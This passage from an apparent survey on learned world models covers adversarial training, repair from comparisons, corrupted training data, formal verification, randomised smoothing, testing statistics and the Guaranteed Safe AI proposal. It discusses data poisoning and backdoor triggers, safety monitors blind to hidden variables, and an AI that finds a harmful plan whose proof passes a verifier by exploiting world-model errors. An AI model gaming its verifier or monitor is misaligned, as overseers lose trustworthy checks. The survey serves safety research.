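Pessimism again hurt performance on some tasks. On hopper data that included expert episodes, RAMBO scored 83.3, while imitating the recordings scored 111.9. On some datasets the best value of $\lambda$ was zero. On six maze tasks with a four-legged robot, RAMBO averaged 11, while the best method without a world model averaged 63. The researchers suggest that methods with a world model may be too aggressive in mazes and run into the walls.

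### Training on inputs that a planner would exploit

RAMBO's opponent changes the outcomes that the model predicts, whereas adversarial training changes the model's inputs and teaches it to predict well despite the change. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training to make a model more robust to a planner that is especially good at finding the model's errors.

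A gradient-based planner starts with a random action sequence and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that most reduces the predicted distance to the goal. An attacker uses the same kind of calculation to alter an image. In a maze task, the planner steadily reduced the predicted distance while the real distance hardly improved. A planner that sampled many sequences, like the one in V-JEPA 2, showed almost no gap between the two distances.

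Agrawal and colleagues tried two remedies on the DINO-WM world model. One ran the planner's action sequences in the simulator and trained the model on the true outcomes, much as Amigo and colleagues did with their humanoid. The other was adversarial training, which solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_z\|_\infty \le \epsilon_z,\; \|\delta_a\|_\infty \le \epsilon_a} \big\|f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\; a_t+\delta_a) - z_{t+1}\big\|^2\Big].$$

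For each recorded step, the program finds a small change to the latent state $z_t$ and the action $a_t$ that increases the prediction error, then trains the model $f_\theta$ to predict the recorded next state from these changed inputs. This training needs no simulator. The table shows success rates in percent over 50 trials.

| Task | Original model | Trained on the planner's sequences | Adversarial training | Original model, sampling planner |
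|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Moving a ball through a maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Passing through a doorway | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

After adversarial training, the gradient-based planner matched or beat the sampling planner on these tasks in about a tenth of the time. The researchers attribute this to smoother predictions. When a tiny change in an action no longer causes a large jump in the predicted outcome, the planner has fewer false optima to get stuck in.

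They also conclude that more data alone won't make this kind of planning work, but the comparison was uneven. On the block task, adversarial training used 20,000 recorded trajectories, while the other remedy used only 6,000 of the planner's sequences. On the doorway task, both used 1,920, but adversarial training trained on them twice. More of the planner's own sequences might still have helped.

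The method roughly doubles the gradient computation in training. On the doorway task, success fell sharply when the changes to the latent state were as large as its normal variation, probably because the altered state no longer represented the same situation. Large changes to the action could teach the model that the choice of action hardly matters, because the target remains the outcome of the original action. The researchers saw no consistent harm from this, but they tested it only on the doorway task, where a slightly different step usually leads to almost the same place. The finding may not hold for tasks such as gripping a cup, where a few millimetres can decide the outcome.

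### Leaving out what could mislead

Some errors come from the latent state itself. RePo showed that a model can ignore a television in the background if it doesn't have to reconstruct the image. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) points out that removing reconstruction isn't enough when the image is corrupted, because even a model without a reconstruction loss, such as TD-MPC2, still encodes the corrupted pixels, which can distort its latent state.

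Even an accurate latent state can mislead a planner that measures distances in it. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) prove that stretching a latent space, and adjusting the encoder and predictor to match, can reverse which of two goals appears closer while keeping every prediction equally accurate. To address this, they use a separate network that estimates how many steps away the goal is. In a task with two rooms, for example, a spot just behind the wall may be close in a straight line but many steps away. For goals 100 steps away, the new estimate raised a sampling planner's success rate from 13% to 73% with one world model but lowered it from 52% to 49% with another.

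Removing detail may also remove the glass near the table-wiping robot from the latent state, and this loss might not show up in a benchmark score. Wang and colleagues include a separate safety cost among the quantities a world model can predict. If the robot's model had to predict broken objects as well as clean tables, its latent state would need to include the glass. But this works only for hazards that the developer thought of and that occur in the training data.

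### Repairing a model with human judgement

A person doesn't have to know how to control a robot to see that its arm has passed through a table. *RENEW* uses such judgements to repair a model that already has exploitable errors. The method starts new predictions mostly from situations in which an ensemble disagrees, and asks which of two predicted transitions is more realistic. The model's own log-likelihood $\ell_\theta$ serves as the score:

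$$P(\sigma^0 \text{ preferred to } \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_\theta(\sigma^0)-\ell_\theta(\sigma^1))}}.$$

Training on the answers makes realistic transitions more likely under the model and unrealistic ones less likely. The wording of the question matters, because a person asked to pick the better of two maze runs might choose the faster one even if the agent walks through a wall in it, which would reinforce the error.

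In the main repair test, the researchers trained models on 500 recorded moves in mazes of different sizes and then fine-tuned them on 1,600 comparisons. The table shows the percentage of moves the models predicted correctly.

| Model | 5 × 5 maze | 10 × 10 | 15 × 15 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 83.8 | 87.6 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| Comparisons from random situations | 89.7 | 93.2 | 92.3 | 93.2 |
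| *RENEW* | 96.5 | 97.2 | 94.4 | 94.9 |

Targeting uncertain situations also helped with puzzles. On a 3 × 3 sliding-tile puzzle, 100,000 comparisons reduced the model's error from 1.32 to 0.21 when they targeted uncertain situations, and to 0.42 when they came from random ones. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game, comparisons from random situations raised the error from 0.038 to 0.043, while *RENEW* lowered it to 0.026.

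The approach did less well in two simple control tasks with continuous movement. In both tasks, random situations gave lower errors than targeted ones when each comparison used the usual two candidates. Two predictions of a smooth movement tend to look alike, so each comparison provides little information. Ensemble disagreement also predicted the model's errors less well.

The comparisons in these experiments all came from a program that knew the true outcome and made no mistakes, not from people. Comparisons are also an inefficient way to train a model from scratch. It took about a million to reach an error comparable to that from 1,000 recorded transitions. The tests measured prediction error, not whether a planner could still exploit the repaired model. In a 10 × 10 maze with up to 400 combinations of position and move, 97.2% accuracy could leave about 11 wrong predictions, and one false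 gap in a wall is enough for a planner to exploit.

### Learning when some of the data are false

All these methods assume that the recorded outcomes are genuine. Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, ask how well an agent can learn a model if an attacker changes some outcomes before the agent sees them. They measure the total corruption $C$ by how much the attacker changes the probabilities of outcomes, added up over all episodes. After $T$ episodes, their algorithm's total regret grows no faster than about

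$$\sqrt{T} + C,$$

apart from factors that depend on the task. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to $C$. Leaving out those factors, 10,000 clean episodes give a total regret of 100, or 0.01 per episode. A total corruption of 1,000 raises this to 0.11. If the attacker corrupts a fixed share of the data, $C$ grows as fast as $T$, and more data won't remove the loss.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, prove a similar limit for learning in general. If an attacker controls a share $\varepsilon$ of the episodes, no algorithm can guarantee a policy with a shortfall below some multiple of $\varepsilon$.

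The algorithm by Ye and colleagues gives less weight to a recorded step if the earlier data contain little information about that situation. One false record of a slow push hardly matters among a thousand genuine ones, but if the only record of a fast push is false, it could determine what the model learns about fast pushes. The lower weight also reduces the influence of genuine rare events, such as near-collisions, which are often the most valuable data for safety. Developers can reduce this problem by collecting several independent records of such events.

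The developer also has to decide in advance how much corruption to tolerate. A higher tolerance covers stronger attacks but weakens the guarantee when the data are clean. If the actual corruption exceeds the tolerance, the guarantee no longer usefully limits the average loss.

This is still theoretical, because the algorithm has to search through all candidate models, and Ye and colleagues leave a practical version to future work. They also assume that the attacker can't insert outcomes that are impossible in reality, so the theory doesn't cover the clips in which a delivery rider vanishes from an open road. Nor does it cover the purchased recordings that Rathbun and colleagues altered, which show safe behaviour and mislead a world model only when it generates new experience from them.

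### Whether robustness carries over

Ye and colleagues point out that resisting corrupted training data and coping with changed conditions after training are different problems. Many of the other threats are also separate problems. RAMBO prepares a policy for dynamics that the recorded data don't determine, but it still fits that data, so it would also learn a false outcome that an attacker had inserted. Fine-tuning on clean data often fails to remove a backdoor.

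Adversarial training of the world model may not protect against an attacker who alters the camera image. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that their method could also help against attackers but didn't test this. Their method alters latent states and actions during training and leaves the encoder unchanged. An altered image may move the latent state much further than the training allowed for, or move it to an ordinary state that represents the wrong scene. A more robust predictor would then predict accurately from the wrong starting point. Parmar trained a small network on altered inputs but reported no gain in reward.

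Neither experiment tested whether training against one attack protects against another. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang and colleagues distinguish attacks on an agent's policy, its value estimates, its latent state and the consistency of its dynamics. To test this directly, researchers could train an agent against one of these attacks and then subject it to the others, adapted to account for its training.

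## Can a learned world model be certified as reliable?

A certificate for a world model has to specify which inputs it covers, how far ahead it applies and what it treats as the truth. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, for example, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) try to prove that a car with automatic emergency braking stops before it hits an obstacle. The claim covers starting distances of up to 60 metres, speeds of up to 30 metres per second and any height of the sun from the horizon to directly overhead. It extends 238 steps ahead, or about 12 seconds. A small neural network that generates the camera images is treated as the truth, so a successful proof applies to a car whose camera images come from this network.

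A car owner needs a claim about real images. Mathematics can settle the claim about the network, but applying that claim to real driving requires evidence about the world.

### When an exact model misses the danger

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove how wide the gap between a model and the world can be. In their example, the real situation has two variables, and the encoder keeps $x_1$ and discards $x_2$. With no control input, and starting from $x_1 = 0$, the system follows

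$$\dot x_1 = 0, \qquad \dot x_2 = k\,x_2, \qquad h = 1 - x_1 - \ell\,x_2,$$

where $k$ and $\ell$ are positive constants and the situation is safe as long as $h$ is at least zero. If $x_2$ starts at zero, it stays there and the system is safe forever. If $x_2$ starts slightly above zero, it grows exponentially and $h$ falls without limit. The latent state is the same constant in both cases, and the world model predicts it with no error at all. A monitor that reads only latent states and actions receives identical data from the safe run and the unsafe one, so no such monitor can tell them apart.

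The same thing happens with a pole balanced on a cart if the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and how fast it changes. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with the same starting tilt, on a track that extends two metres either side of the centre. In the first run the cart began at rest in the centre, and in the second it began 1.5 metres out and moving outwards. The latent states matched throughout, but the first cart ran off one end of the track after 9.0 seconds and the second ran off the other end after 1.8 seconds.

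Earlier research gave conditions under which a safety guarantee in latent space carries over to the real system. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, describes these conditions as an approximate match between the latent dynamics and the true dynamics. The conditions also require that no unsafe situation share a latent state with a certified one, and this requirement fails in both examples.

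A certificate is impossible here because the discarded variable is invisible to the encoder, grows by itself and can reduce safety without limit. If it settles down instead, a guarantee is possible, but with a margin. Let $\phi$ be the safety value that the filter computes from the latent state, and let $D$ be the largest amount by which real safety can fall below a reference value among situations that share a latent state. For a suitably calibrated filter, Mootz and colleagues show that

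$$h \;\ge\; \phi - D \;\ge\; -(\sigma + D_{\max}),$$

where $\sigma$ grows with the model's prediction error and $D_{\max}$ is the largest $D$ over all latent states the system can reach. To keep the real system safe, the designer has to build both margins into the filter. In one simulation, the filter reported a safety value of 0.5 while the real value could be as low as 0.1. When the hidden variable settled more slowly, the worst real value dropped below zero and the filter still reported 0.5.

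A developer cannot detect this from prediction error, the usual measure of a world model's quality. Mootz and colleagues trained 60 small encoders for the cart and pole, half of them with an extra objective that kept the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. The encoders with the extra objective had a somewhat larger prediction error on average (1.29 compared with 0.96), but their median estimate of $D_{\max}$ was 0.03, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary encoders. The estimated guarantee covered a usable part of the track for 29 of these 30 encoders and for none of the ordinary ones. Almost all the encoders in both groups kept the cart on the track in practice, so the groups differed in what a developer could guarantee rather than in how well the cart behaved.

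These encoders received the true state of the cart during training, which a system that learns from camera images doesn't have. The theory also doesn't cover encoders with memory, such as Dreamer's.

### Bounding what a network can predict

Formal verification can still establish what a model will predict for every input in a given range, including inputs that nobody tests. The basic technique is bound propagation. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) uses its simplest form, which passes a box of possible values through the network one layer at a time. If the inputs to a layer lie between $a$ and $b$, its outputs before the activation function lie between

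$$W^+ a + W^- b + c \quad\text{and}\quad W^+ b + W^- a + c,$$

where $W^+$ and $W^-$ contain the positive and negative weights and $c$ is the bias. For example, a neuron that computes $2x_1 - x_2$ from two inputs between 0 and 1 gives a value between −1 and 2. The common activation function ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which leaves a range from 0 to 2.

Boxes are sound, meaning that they never leave out a possible value, but they can be very loose. Suppose two neurons output the same number $x$, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the box method gives a range from −1 to 1 because it treats the two neurons as independent.

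Better verifiers bound each neuron by straight lines that depend on the original input, so links of this kind survive. For a ReLU whose input $z$ lies between a negative $l$ and a positive $u$, the lines are

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},$$

with any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The verifier can adjust $\alpha$ to tighten the final bound. If the bound is still too loose, the verifier divides the problem, either by splitting the range of inputs or by treating the cases $z < 0$ and $z > 0$ separately. ReLU is exactly linear in each of those cases. This search is called branch and bound, and Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, extend it from single networks to whole control systems. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one such verifier, shows how to obtain guaranteed bounds on the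 next state from a box of current states. By default, the program refines the bounds for up to six minutes.

To cover later steps, the verifier uses the bounds on the next state as the new starting box and repeats the calculation. The resulting boxes are called reachable sets. If none of them touches an unsafe region, the model can't predict a failure from any state in the first box. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the boxes also contain states that the model never reaches.

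### Why long horizons are hard

The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a dynamics model limits how much one step can stretch the distance between two states:

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\|.$$

After $t$ steps, the distance may have grown by a factor of $L^t$. With $L = 1.2$, an initial error can grow by a factor of up to 38 in 20 steps and about 9,100 in 50. An uncertainty of one millimetre in a cup's position could therefore grow to 3.8 centimetres after 20 steps and 9 metres after 50.

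A verifier can compensate by starting from smaller boxes, but the number of boxes rises steeply with the number of variables. To offset a growth factor of 38 in every direction, it has to cut each variable's range into about 38 pieces, which makes some 1,500 boxes for two variables and about $10^{19}$ for twelve. Real systems rarely stretch in every direction at every step, so a Lipschitz bound usually far overestimates the growth. *From Global to Local* (2026) replaces it with an estimate based on sampled trajectories, which is less conservative but makes the guarantee probabilistic.

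Methods that give tighter bounds take more computing time. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a network to generate a 96-by-96-pixel camera image from the true state, then used it to verify controllers that take only images as input. They compared four ways of bounding the system's behavior over 20 steps. The table shows the average gap between the highest and lowest safety margins each method left possible, and the computing time for each box of starting states.

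| Method | Pole on a cart: gap | Time | Braking car: gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.695 | 0.07 s | 1.960 | 0.13 s |
| Linear bounds, mixed forward and backward | 0.013 | 0.81 s | 0.624 | 1.85 s |
| Linear bounds, fully backward | 0.010 | 53 s | 0.231 | 98 s |
| Star sets (a more flexible shape) | 0.010 | 894 s | 0.205 | 149 s |

The third method reduced the gap for the braking car by almost two thirds, but a complete verification needs thousands of such calculations, so Geng and colleagues chose the second.

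Developers can also train a model to be easier to verify. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) add the size of the reachable sets to the training loss. Their models of block-pushing and drone flight lost a little accuracy but had much smaller reachable sets. Long horizons remained difficult. In a drone test five times as long as the main ones, 42% of the runs ended with infinitely large sets, and splitting the starting boxes reduced this to 24%.

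Another approach avoids counting steps by finding an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves once it is inside, as long as the control inputs stay within known limits. *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (Betteti, 2026) presents a network whose structure makes such regions available without a separate verification stage, and tests it on systems that include a small drone with 12 state variables. The certified region is computed for the learned model of the drone, so the guarantee may not hold for the drone itself.

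### The largest systems so far

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017) learned a system's dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. They verified a region from which the controller always brought the system back to its target, then expanded that region using new data collected only inside it. The guarantee depended on correct uncertainty estimates and a known limit on how fast the dynamics can change. They demonstrated the method on a simulated pendulum.

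Newer tools handle more variables and longer horizons, though not always with a learned model:

| System | State variables | Steps | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking with generated colour images | 2 | 238 | 82% of starting cells resolved | Akinwande and colleagues, *Stochastic World Models* |
| Pole on a cart with generated images | 4 | 20 | 92% of the starting region resolved | Geng and colleagues |
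| Cruise control with known equations | 6 | 50 | Proved safe | Akinwande and colleagues, *Closing the Loop* |
| Quadrotor drone with known equations | 12 | 50 | None of six tools succeeded | Akinwande and colleagues, *Closing the Loop* |
| Swarm of six quadrotors | 72 | 100 | Reachable sets computed | Shen and Chou |

The swarm result shows how far the bounding method can scale. On average, the certified sets were only 1.37 times as wide in position as the spread of 100,000 sampled runs, and the calculation took a fifth of a second. But the samples came from simulation, so the comparison measures how tight the bounds are, not how well the equations describe real drones.

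The braking study comes closest to verifying a system that relies on a learned world model. Its network has 28,591 parameters and generates 32-by-32-pixel images from the distance to the obstacle and the height of the sun. Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. After 550 hours on a high-end graphics processor, they had proved 4,677 cells safe and found a failing example in another 3,498. They had not yet analysed most of the remaining 1,825, and estimated that the full analysis would take about 3,600 hours.

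Even this network only generates images, which is part of what a world model does. Known equations describe how the car moves. The small Dreamer-type agents in *ARB4WM* have about 420 times as many parameters, and they also have a memory.

The study also found a conflict between accuracy and verifiability. The benchmark's original distance estimator uses attention, a mechanism common in modern networks whose outputs verifiers can bound only loosely. A simpler convolutional network had an average error of 38 centimetres, compared with 17 for the original. But with ten hours of computing, the researchers could verify 120 cells with the simpler network and only 10 with the original. A developer who needs a proof may therefore have to accept a car that judges distances less accurately.

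Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their network to the camera it replaces. One way to make the connection is to enlarge every reachable set $R_t$ by the model's largest real error $\epsilon$:

$$R_{t+1} = f(R_t, a_t) \oplus [-\epsilon, \epsilon],$$

where $\oplus$ means adding every possible error to every predicted state. If $\epsilon$ really does limit the error wherever the system goes, the real state stays inside the sets. The safe-horizon theorem requires the same kind of limit. No proof about the network can supply it, so it has to come from measurements. Shen and Chou suggest conformal prediction, which loses its guarantee when a planner or attacker chooses the new cases.

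### Guarantees from added noise

Bound propagation does not scale to large networks, but a developer can obtain a weaker guarantee by adding random noise to the inputs. This method, randomised smoothing, treats the whole agent as a black box. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the noisy versions of the genuine and altered images are hard to tell apart, so the agent must behave similarly on both.

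Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method from single images to whole episodes. The developer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation, runs many episodes and estimates the share $p$ that reach a chosen score. Suppose an attacker then makes changes $\delta_t$ with a limited total size,

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \;\le\; B.$$

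The share of episodes that still reach the score is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 99% of episodes succeed without an attack, at least 91% succeed when $B$ equals $\sigma$, 63% when it is twice as large and 25% when it is three times as large. The result holds even if the attacker watches the episode and adapts each change to what has happened so far.

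The guarantee weakens as episodes get longer because $B$ covers the entire episode. An attacker who makes a change of size $r$ to each of $T$ images uses up $r\sqrt{T}$, so the change tolerated per image shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Take colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, with values from 0 to 1 and noise of 0.1. If 99% of episodes succeed without an attack, the guarantee ensures that half succeed under attack only if the attacker alters a single image and moves each value by at most about half a colour step. If the attacker alters 100 images, the limit falls to about a twentieth of a step per image, while typical attacks use eight steps or more.

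Adding more noise would raise the limit, but it would also lower $p$, because the agent would have to act on noisier images. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who move the furniture, since that changes the image by far more than any realistic $B$. And if the developer runs the episodes in a learned simulator, the guarantee applies only to that simulator.

### How much testing is enough?

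A developer can avoid the question of model accuracy by testing the finished system in the real world and counting failures. Suppose the system fails with probability $p$ in each hour, independently of other hours. The probability of $n$ hours without failure is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%, so

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{p}.$$

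By the statistical rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in a million hours takes about three million hours of testing without a failure, or 342 years for a single robot working around the clock. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need 125 days. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

The calculation assumes that the test conditions match the conditions of use. Three million hours on dry motorways provide little evidence of reliability in snow. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but developers may update a world model every few weeks. Strictly speaking, each update restarts the count unless the developer can show that the change doesn't affect safety.

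The rule of three gives no protection against an attacker, because it covers only situations that arise by chance. Suppose one scene in a trillion makes a robot fail, and the robot meets a new scene every second. Three million hours of testing contain about 11 billion scenes, so the test has a 99% chance of missing the dangerous one. An attacker who has found that scene on a copy of the system only has to set it up once. Backdoors are an extreme case, because a trigger like the magenta sphere in the study by Huang and colleagues would never appear in normal testing.

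### Testing inside a learned simulator

Real-world testing is expensive, so developers increasingly run tests inside world models. Google's Veo simulator for robot policies, from December 2025, ranked familiar policies well but underestimated their success. In February 2026 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, announced the Waymo World Model, built on Google's Genie 3. It generates camera and laser-scanner data, including for events that Waymo's cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado. A simulator would be most useful for these rare events, but developers also have the fewest recordings of them to check it against.

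A good ranking helps a developer choose between policies, but a safety claim needs an absolute failure rate. Let $m$ be the share of trials in which the simulator shows success although the real robot would fail. Then

$$p_{\text{real}} \;\le\; p_{\text{simulated}} + m.$$

More simulated trials can make the estimate of the first term on the right more precise, but only real trials can measure the second. The Veo evaluation used more than 1,600 real trials. Even if the simulator had predicted the outcome of every one correctly, the rule of three would show only that $m$ is below about 0.19%. No amount of simulation could then support a claim that the robot fails less often than about once in 530 trials.

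Some simulators are also wrong in a dangerous direction, like the two in *GroundedDream* that overestimated success.

The test is circular if the simulator shares its errors with the system it is meant to check. If a policy has learned to exploit a video model's false grasps, a test in the same model, or in one fine-tuned from the same weights, will show a high success rate. Wang and colleagues also ask whether the simulator covers the conditions of use. They contrast learned simulators with conventional physics simulators, which can come with explicit assumptions, such as rigid objects or a range of friction, that an engineer can check. An engineer cannot check the limits of a learned simulator in the same way, because they depend on its training data and on how well it generalises.

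A learned simulator is more dependable for finding failures than for ruling them out. If a policy drops a glass in simulation, the developer can repeat the situation on the real robot to see whether it drops the glass there too, but if the policy never drops one, the developer has no specific situation to check.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to build safety assurance for advanced AI around an explicit world model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a system with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that people can check. The guarantee can be probabilistic. For a policy $\pi$ and a set $\mathcal{W}$ of world models that might be true, it could take the form

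$$P_w(\text{harm} \mid \pi) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } w \in \mathcal{W}.$$

The world model in this proposal does not have to be a neural network. The paper ranks possible world models by how much assurance they offer, with opaque trained networks near the bottom and models formally derived from physical laws near the top.

Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model for the harms that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and that the physical world is too complex to model with the necessary precision. For example, a proof that a new molecule will not harm anyone would require a detailed model of the human body and accurate data about the body's starting state.

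Model exploitation is another difficulty. An AI that searches for a plan the verifier will accept may find a harmful one whose proof is valid but relies on an error in the world model.

Proponents reply that a world model can be useful without being complete. It can be cautious and allow for a wide range of outcomes, just as an engineer designs a bridge for more than the expected load. Proponents would start with narrow uses, where the physics is well understood, and have AI systems help write models that people then inspect. A monitor could also compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simple backup system when the two differ.

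The caution argument is strong for a machine in a fenced-off factory cell, where engineers can list most of what might go wrong. It is weaker for a robot in a home, because a model that allows for everything a child or a pet might do may leave the robot with almost no permitted actions. The monitoring argument faces the problem Mootz and colleagues identified, that a monitor can't react to a danger that leaves no trace in its data. Extra sensors help, but someone first has to know what they should measure.

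Dalrymple designed the best-known programme in this area, Safeguarded AI, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed with £59 million. Related research is still at an early stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a research agenda, proposes agents that learn a predictive model and build a symbolic version of it at the same time, so that a verifier can work on the symbolic version. It points to methods for measuring how much accuracy the symbolic version loses. Barrett, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, also worked on the braking study, which has a world model, a specification and a verifier. That study needed hundreds of hours of computing to check a car with two state variables. Faster verifiers would shorten that time, but they would not make the generated images more like those from a real camera.

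### What regulators and standards require

Current rules require evidence and precautions, but not proof that a learned model matches the world. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial inputs. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. The Act does not set a maximum failure rate or specify how strong an attack a system must withstand, so its effect depends largely on the technical standards that put these duties into practice.

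The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, calls for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. A developer could include a proof about a world model in the safety case, but would also have to justify assuming that the model is accurate enough for the conditions in which the product will operate.
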